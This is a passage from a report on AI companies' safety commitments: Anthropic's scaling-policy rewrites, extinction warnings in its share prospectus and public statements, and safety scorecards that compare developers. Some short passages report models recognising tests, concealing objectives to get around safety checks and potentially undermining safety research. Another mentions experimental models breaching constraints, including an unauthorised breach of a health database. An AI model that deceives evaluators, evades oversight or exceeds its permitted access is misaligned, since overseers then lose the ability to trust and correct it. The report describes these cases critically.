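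The Constitution goal is the most troubling entry. Anthropic had promised to publish changes to the document within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it moved the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text, and called this a clarification. If Anthropic revised the text on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 August.

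In October Anthropic retired the whole goal. It had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution because, it said, those checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to drop a check, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. The roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, although Anthropic promises concrete plans in that area in its policy. The company has not said when it will set a new goal.

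Anthropic said it postponed the security project to move people to broader security work, which may well have been the right decision. But outsiders can't tell a change of priorities from a failure to deliver, and Anthropic has said it will try not to use the latter as a reason to weaken its goals. One possible check is that the policy requires each Risk Report to discuss roadmap changes and missed goals, so a reviewer with access to the private version could ask about them.

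### The broken-promise dispute

Critics of version 3.0 object that Anthropic let people believe its earlier commitments were binding. Mowshowitz quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger quoted the first version of the policy, in which Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another commenter, aysja, wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise.

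Hubinger replied that he had only claimed the policy made the lines clear, and that Anthropic could always have moved them. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for giving too strong an impression, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had included an escape clause in case rivals did not adopt similar safeguards.

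According to GovAI, that clause applied in 2023 only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it covered any rival that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

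The clause is a weak defence of the February change because Anthropic didn't use it. Version 3.0 describes the danger of pausing while others race ahead but states that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic rewrote the rule before the exception applied. Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic had waited until the last moment, other companies would have learned that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. That is a fair point, but they could draw a similar lesson from the early rewrite.

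The revision process offered some protection against casual changes, but it gave no say to the people who had relied on the promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that, before the rewrite, an Anthropic spokesperson disputed that the policy "can be updated at any time" and said the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year before it happened.

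GovAI thinks Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly and add other measures. GovAI prefers the last because it thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company will not follow. It reacted negatively at first and became more positive mainly because of the roadmap and the Risk Reports. It still worries that other companies will drop their own commitments without publishing similar disclosures.

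Many critics agree with part of this. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, and Habryka called the old policy unworkable. They still think the company should lose trust over the change. The critics are right that Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense, judging by the first version's wording and what employees said about it. GovAI is probably also right that announcing the change early was better than hiding it.

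### Whether a goal binds less than a condition

Mowshowitz's main practical objection is that nothing in the new policy blocks a release. If Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, it can still release its next model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old trigger as binary: Anthropic would stop training past a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe.

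Karnofsky replies that the old policy motivated people mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew its leaders had publicly endorsed its goal, and that the prospect of embarrassment or a bad performance review can still motivate them. He also thinks achievable goals work better, just as a runner may go faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. He says the company worked urgently towards ASL-3, which it could reach, but less urgently towards ASL-4, which seemed to require either measures unlikely to succeed or a pause lasting years.

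The 2026 record supports both views. Anthropic met the red-teaming goal early, even though it faced no penalty for missing it. But the secure research environment was four and a half months late, and Anthropic did not have to delay any model as a result.

METR's finding about research acceleration shows how much the change matters. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves if its research had accelerated dramatically, so whether its pace had really doubled could have decided whether it was allowed to continue. Under the current policy, Anthropic has to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals can all make a strong case for safety and its own safeguards have fallen behind theirs. The old condition would have constrained Anthropic in the situation it was written for, but it would also have given the company a much stronger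 reason to argue that 1.97 falls short of doubling.

### Amendments since February

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it specified that its research threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. It also said it could still pause when the policy did not require it. In version 3.3, on 26 May, it redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to depend on whether a model can replace scarce experts.

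Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the research threshold again on 8 July. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year, would have slowed to 5 without AI's help, and stays at 10 with it. AI has doubled the pace from 5 to 10, but Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold because overall progress hasn't sped up. This reasoning is sound if the threshold is meant to detect a runaway loop. But Anthropic changed the definition one week before the date when METR thinks the company may have met the threshold, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge.

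The definition also affects outside scrutiny, because Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't assess its conclusions. A stricter threshold therefore postpones the compulsory review, although Anthropic has voluntarily invited METR to conduct several reviews.

Version 3.4 of the policy helps public scrutiny of the reports by requiring Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version, though Anthropic had already done this in February. But it also weakens an internal check. The policy relies on employees to object if Anthropic redacts too much from the public version, and Anthropic no longer has to show the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

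The most useful amendment for outsiders was version 3.2, on 29 April. Under it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic will ask reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, and may restrict them only from disclosing confidential information.

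A review that the Trust requests can be private, so the public may never learn the findings. The board could also remove the Trust's new powers without its consent, because changing the policy only requires consulting the Trust.

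## Extinction warnings in public statements and in a share prospectus

Before any of their companies had published a safety framework, leaders of frontier developers were warning that AI could kill everyone. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers.

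The statement was short enough that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. But someone who put the risk at 1% could endorse the same words as someone who put it at 50%, and signing didn't commit either of them to do anything.

### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 were more pointed. The first came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and said frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", as reported in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, a little-known website. He still thought the safety work there was sincere, but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

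Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. He also judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). These views are compatible because most of the danger he has in mind would come from later models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published the following weekend, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that developers must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He did not call for a halt, and said progress would "still seem fast". Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably, and Altman also gave a warning at the United Nations that month.

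By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public throughout this period. In June it confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a version that Reuters saw in late September. The company filed publicly on 26 October and amended the filing a week later.

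The section on risk factors, the things that could hurt an investment, attracted attention for its length. It took up roughly 80 of the draft's 261 main pages (31%), compared with about 38 of 277 (14%) for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The section grew to 93 of 335 pages in the public filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

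The length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger, though. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors and 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum computer maker Quantinuum used 50,400 words in its prospectus for the same section, and few people think quantum computers will cause human extinction. Much of the difference between Anthropic and Meta, which went public in 2012, probably comes from changes in how lawyers write these documents.

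The sentence on extinction is also weaker than the headlines suggested. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, in which Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That statement would be true even if no Anthropic executive shared these concerns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The sentence gives no probability, although Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

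Other passages are more useful to an outsider because they concern things Anthropic has observed:

- In the September draft, Anthropic repeated the admission from its August Risk Report that models may recognise its tests, which limits how well it can assess their safety.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline.
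- Its models do a growing share of its safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work.
- Its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone build chemical or biological weapons.
- A catastrophe could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, is able to cover.

The insurance passage deserves more attention than it got. If insurers cannot cover the damage and it exceeds Anthropic's assets, the victims bear the remaining losses, which is a familiar argument for regulating a dangerous industry.

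Reuters found no figure in the draft for how much Anthropic spends on safety research. The company called this work "resource-intensive", said its returns were uncertain, and said it has to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. The closest public figure is Anthropic's one-week estimate of the share of its research computing power that goes to safety. Investors would learn more from an annual spending figure with a fixed definition, which an auditor could check, than from more warnings about possible disasters.

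### What the law requires and what it rewards

The prospectus is the main part of the registration statement that a company files on Form S-1. An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires the prospectus to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company has to explain how each risk affects it or its shares, and the rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company.

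Anthropic tells investors that AI could progress beyond its "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that this could adversely affect its business. The warning is understated because the disclosure rule exists to protect investors' money. The rule doesn't require companies to assess whether the danger to everyone else is acceptable.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or omitted one that was required by the rules or needed to keep the rest from misleading. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, though wilful falsehood is also a crime. The company has very few defences, while its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Someone who bought 100 shares at Anthropic's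 offering price of $83 and sold them at $60 could claim up to $2,300, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes.

The SEC's staff can review a filing and ask for changes, but they don't inspect the company's models. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Most checking happens later, in court, if the shares fall and someone sues.

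A warning can also protect the company that gives it. Under a doctrine known as "bespeaks caution", courts may reject a claim about an optimistic forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. Congress created a similar protection in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on the courts' version. A shareholder would also struggle to claim that the company failed to disclose the risk of rogue models if the prospectus discussed it at length. Cautious lawyers will therefore include almost any disaster that seems relevant.

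The protection is weaker when a company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 and 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California allowed shareholders to pursue claims of this kind against Alphabet and Facebook, although those cases concerned periodic reports and a different legal provision. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had this problem in mind. The filing says the company's safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

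The prospectus therefore combines enforceable reporting with voluntary disclosure. The law requires Anthropic to include a section on risks and penalises material falsehoods in it, but leaves the company a lot of freedom over emphasis and precision. Legal liability has little effect on the extinction warning, because nobody would be alive to sue if it came true. Liability matters more for claims about incidents, safeguards and costs, where a misleading account could come to light while the company still exists.

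The statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold is a more precise warning. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) identified this statement as new in the November amendment. "May" and "imminently" are both vague, but the threshold's definition is public and the company tracks the underlying figure. If internal estimates had already been clearly past the threshold, using "may" would have been risky under Section 11.

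### What a warning tells an outsider

A warning is informative only if a company that did not mean it would be less likely to give it. As an illustration, suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a company sincerely believes AI could cause extinction. A sincere company would issue a warning with probability 0.8. An insincere one, which wants the publicity, would do so with probability 0.6. After hearing the warning, the outsider should think:

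P(sincere | warning) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57%

So the warning raises the probability of sincerity by only seven percentage points. With the same numbers, silence would change it more, lowering it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%. If lawyers advised every AI company to put the same sentence in its prospectus, the probability of issuing the warning would approach 1 for sincere and insincere companies alike, and the outsider's estimate would stay at 50%. Repeating the warning would add little evidence, because a company with a motive to issue it once still has that motive the next month.

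A warning is stronger evidence of sincerity when the company gives something up to act on it. Suppose 40% of sincere companies would delay a valuable product because of the danger, but only 5% of insincere ones would. If the probability that a company was sincere started at 50%, a delay would raise it to 0.2 / 0.225, or 89%, even though most sincere companies would not delay.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the danger is real from the sincerity of a warning. Coxon and Hubinger could be entirely sincere and still wrong about the risk, and a company could issue a correct warning for cynical reasons. Outsiders need the evidence behind the warning, such as test results and incidents.

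| Warning | Probability or date | Action attached | Cost to the person or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | None | None | Very low |
| Coxon, September 2026 | No figure in the accounts above | He resigned | His job |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | None | Possible friction with his employer before a share sale |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | No probability of extinction in its opening argument | A call for developers to slow down | Legal risk, and sales if a slowdown happens |
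| Prospectus on extinction, October 2026 | None | None | Low, since the sentence is hard to prove false |
| Prospectus on acceleration, November 2026 | "Imminently" | None | Liability if Anthropic knew otherwise |

Coxon's resignation is the best evidence of sincerity here, because he gave up a job at a company that was about to sell shares at a very high price. But it only shows what one employee believed, and the many who stayed may have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence. Hubinger's estimate is the most specific about extinction, but outsiders can't judge the accuracy of a single forecast of this kind, because survival is more likely whether the true risk was 1% or 15%.

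Forecasts of intermediate events would be easier to score. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September that AI could be capable, within six to twelve months, of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Outsiders can check this forecast between March and September 2027, but they may disagree about whether it came true because he said only that AI "could be capable" of this. If he had named a test that a model would pass by then, evaluators could run it.

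Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects describing AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right, but that is a reason to publish two numbers instead of none. For example, a company might put the risk at 15% if development continues at the current pace and 5% if developers slow down together. Readers could then see how much the company thinks slowing down would reduce the risk.

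The simplest way to make a warning credible is to attach an action to it. For example, a company could announce that it will hold back its next model until outside evaluators confirm that a particular safeguard works. Anthropic instead released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown and had not promised to stop releasing products, so this was less hypocritical than it appears, but the company did not visibly give anything up by publishing the essay. In September, OpenAI shelved a planned model that Reuters reported had fallen short in alignment tests. That was a better signal than a speech because the company gave up a release.

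### What followed the warnings

The September warnings got attention. Semafor wrote that existential fears about AI "broke containment" in the week Coxon resigned, and noted that the singer Sheryl Crow had joined the discussion. The Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) found that debate over whether such scenarios are plausible had intensified after several executives endorsed slowing development.

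Within weeks of the warnings, on 29 September, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, met President Trump at the White House to discuss AI, and companies signed a set of voluntary commitments the same day. It is unclear how much the warnings contributed. The press was also reporting that experimental models had violated their constraints, including an OpenAI model that breached an Australian health database, and those incidents might have led to a meeting anyway.

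The warnings also led to a lawsuit, which the people who gave them probably did not want. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Customers have an interest in the matter because a slowdown could leave them paying the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them.

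The subscribers face a difficulty because American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and several executives can reach the same opinion without making an agreement. Courts generally look for evidence of an actual agreement, beyond similar behaviour. Public statements can be part of that evidence if a company uses them to invite rivals to act together, and an essay asking the whole industry to slow down is at least an invitation of some sort.

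Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the experts in *AI & Antitrust*, a set of answers that the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help outsiders as well as the companies, because a company is now legally safe issuing a vague statement of alarm but takes on more legal risk if it proposes a specific joint limit, which would be far more informative.

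The warnings did not deter investors. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November, the day the SEC declared the registration effective, the company priced 980 million shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). This valued it at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares jumped when trading began the next day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic announced that the underwriters had used their full option to buy more shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion, worth about $93.5 billion at the offering price (Anthropic, 2026).

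The sceptics Krudy quotes had other concerns. One investment chief thought the valuation was too high given the uncertainty about competition and market size, and the investor Ken Fisher said better times to buy often come later.

This doesn't show that investors disbelieved the warning. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would bonds, houses and the shares of every other company. An investor who thinks extinction has a 10% chance therefore gains no protection by refusing to buy. But a smaller disaster, such as a serious accident, could ruin Anthropic and leave the rest of an investor's savings intact, so the share price should reflect that risk.

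New shareholders also have little power to make the company safer. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority of the board. This may help the company resist pressure to cut corners, but investors alarmed by the risk factors can do little except sell their shares.

### Whether the alarm is marketing

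Anthropic benefits commercially from talking about danger. The State of AI argues that existential risk was for years an unusually easy subject for the company, because talking about the danger helped it stand out as the responsible developer. Ortutay writes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety.

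Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, focuses on who gains from a slowdown. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing its share sale when Amodei called for one. If everyone slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead and has longer to earn money from its best models. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but concludes that the people running the race should not also set its pace. This objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, so it is stronger than the accusation of hype.

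Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit the company). One reply is that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Many other people who warn of extinction have nothing to sell. This is good evidence that he believes what he says, but it doesn't show that his estimate is right.

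The prospectus is also some evidence against the idea that extinction warnings are mainly a sales technique. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic tried to sound as normal as possible in the document it used to sell $81 billion of shares, which is where the warnings should be most vivid if their main purpose is to sell. But customers, recruits and politicians may respond to alarm in a way that investors don't, so a company could still benefit from using alarming language in essays and leaving it out of a prospectus.

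Whether the charge about regulation is fair depends on which rules a company asks for. A licence that costs $50 million a year would barely affect Anthropic but would shut out most start-ups. A reporting duty that covers only the largest developers would burden Anthropic but not most start-ups. Outsiders can judge Amodei's legislative proposals by asking which companies they would burden, without first deciding what he really thinks.

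Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic also said in the September draft that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier. These statements are consistent with Amodei's essay only because Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. An investor who read both documents would have good reason to expect the company to keep accelerating until its rivals agree to stop.

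## Scorecards that compare companies and track kept promises

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about their plans and risks than most of their rivals, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the industry. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table combines its findings with grades from the previous edition (2025).

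| Company | Safety framework | Whistleblowing policy | Answered the 2026 survey | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Published | Yes | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Published | Published | Yes | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Published | Some details | Yes | C | B- |
| Meta | Published | Some details | Yes | D- | D+ |
| xAI | Published | Not published | No | C | D |
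| Z.ai | None | Not published | Yes | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | Not published | No | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | None | Not published | No | C- | D- |
| Mistral | None | Not published | No | Not graded | D- |

Six of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade for information sharing in July. Google DeepMind and Meta improved.

The five published frameworks have different gaps. Google DeepMind's covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, but outsiders can't tell which body could stop a release over executives' objections. Meta's describes threats in detail but does not disclose its thresholds. xAI's has thresholds but no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one, and it reports no test results on automated AI research.

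None of the three Chinese developers (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) has published a framework. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so they do not judge these companies only by Western habits of self-governance. The reviewers still called leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". But they found Z.ai more transparent overall than its Chinese peers, and credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave. The institute listed no progress for DeepSeek.

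### How a sentence becomes a percentage

A more detailed evaluation covers only the text of safety frameworks. Researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked every score for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

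One criterion is whether a company defines, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. For misuse, xAI's framework sets the limit at "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain kinds of attack. That is unusually specific, but xAI sets no such limit for losing control of its models. It therefore scored 50%, which means decent information with important gaps. Meta scored 75% because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

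xAI did worse on related criteria, partly because it does not state how likely such an attack would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. Its combined score for defining acceptable risk was 13%. The 65 criteria fall into four groups with equal weight, and xAI scored 22% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 5% for treating them and 16% for governance. Its overall score is therefore (22 + 21 + 5 + 16) / 4 = 16%.

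The researchers published their reasoning for every score, so a company can see how to raise its own. xAI, for example, could gain points by adding a paragraph on loss of control, even if it changed nothing else.

Checking which topics a framework covers is an even less demanding test. METR found capability thresholds in nine published policies, including all five in the table above. But in the more detailed evaluation, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds.

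Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the evaluation, and both lost points. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research using the example of progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 it replaced that wording with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

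Removing that number makes it harder to compare companies on the risk for which outsiders now have the best estimates. METR's main estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the old pace, is close to Anthropic's own threshold but far below the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, which is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. There is no way to tell whether the same pace at Google DeepMind would count as "substantial".

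G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, received the third-highest score, 24%. The evaluators disclosed that their organisation had helped write G42's framework. They also noted that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than the text of their frameworks. Its 37 indicators fall into six areas, including testing, current harms, governance and preparation for existential risk. Seven outside experts divided the areas among them, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

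| Company | Score for framework text | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | No framework | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 1.02 | 0.47 |
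| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | 0.33 |

The two scorecards rank Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite order. One rates Meta's written framework slightly higher because it makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's more often leaves the company a choice. The institute's scorecard puts Google DeepMind well ahead because it also counts factors such as safety research and outside testing.

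The average score for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Part of this drop may come from changes to the index, which added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use.

The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but this took it just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of five reviewers lowers a company's grade in one area by a single step, such as from B to B-, the company's score in that area falls by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01. Three such changes would account for OpenAI's whole decline. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its discussion of the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

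The institute also has a stake in the results of two of the ten indicators for information sharing. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could oppose the ban and still disclose everything about its models.

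The index is more useful for spotting changes that several companies made at once. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and some have made their restraint depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's February rewrite was part of this wider retreat. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety.

### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 indicators to score what companies disclose about how they build their main models, how the models work, and how people use them. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each at 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history.

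The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it dropped. The drop does not by itself measure how much individual companies changed, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. For example, if nine companies had kept an average of 58 and four newcomers had scored 20 each, the average would have dropped to 46 without any company disclosing less.

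Companies could submit reports on their own models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, OpenAI, Meta and four others did so, and the researchers had to write the reports for six companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic's place in the second group is a little surprising, given how much it publishes elsewhere. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) discloses that one of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

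### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report publicly on risks. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies complied.

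*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of 480 answers (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. That is low agreement for yes-or-no questions, and much of the disagreement came from vague commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children" that didn't specify how.

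The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Average scores for individual commitments ranged from about 17% to 92%. The lowest was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but the company scores they describe fit only the lower figure. The highest was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but many companies got full marks there because they don't make models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government.

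A company can score zero and still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Companies in the first group to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the second, but the first group may already have been behaving that way before signing, so a high score does not show that the promise changed anything. Measuring the effect of signing would require comparing signatories' behaviour before and after, ideally alongside similar companies that never signed.

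### Three promises with dates or numbers

OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to controlling superintelligent AI, and created its Superalignment team to lead the work. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That summer he described the pledge as committing at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

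The two versions of the pledge could commit very different amounts of computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and was using 1,000 units a year by 2026. The original pledge would come to 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. Under Altman's later wording, safety work would get 200 units in 2026 alone, but it could include many projects unrelated to superintelligence. Outsiders can't check either version without figures for total computing power and a definition of safety work.

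Google's lapse was shorter. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that documentation would come when the model was generally available. Google kept to that rule by publishing the card before general availability, but the public was already using the model, and the White House commitments called for reports on all significant public releases. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a similar promise from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The company replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

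xAI also signed the Seoul commitments, which required a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline in May passed without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels, and the final version came out on 20 August. In between, xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share test results, and it published one only six weeks later. The final framework also omitted specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

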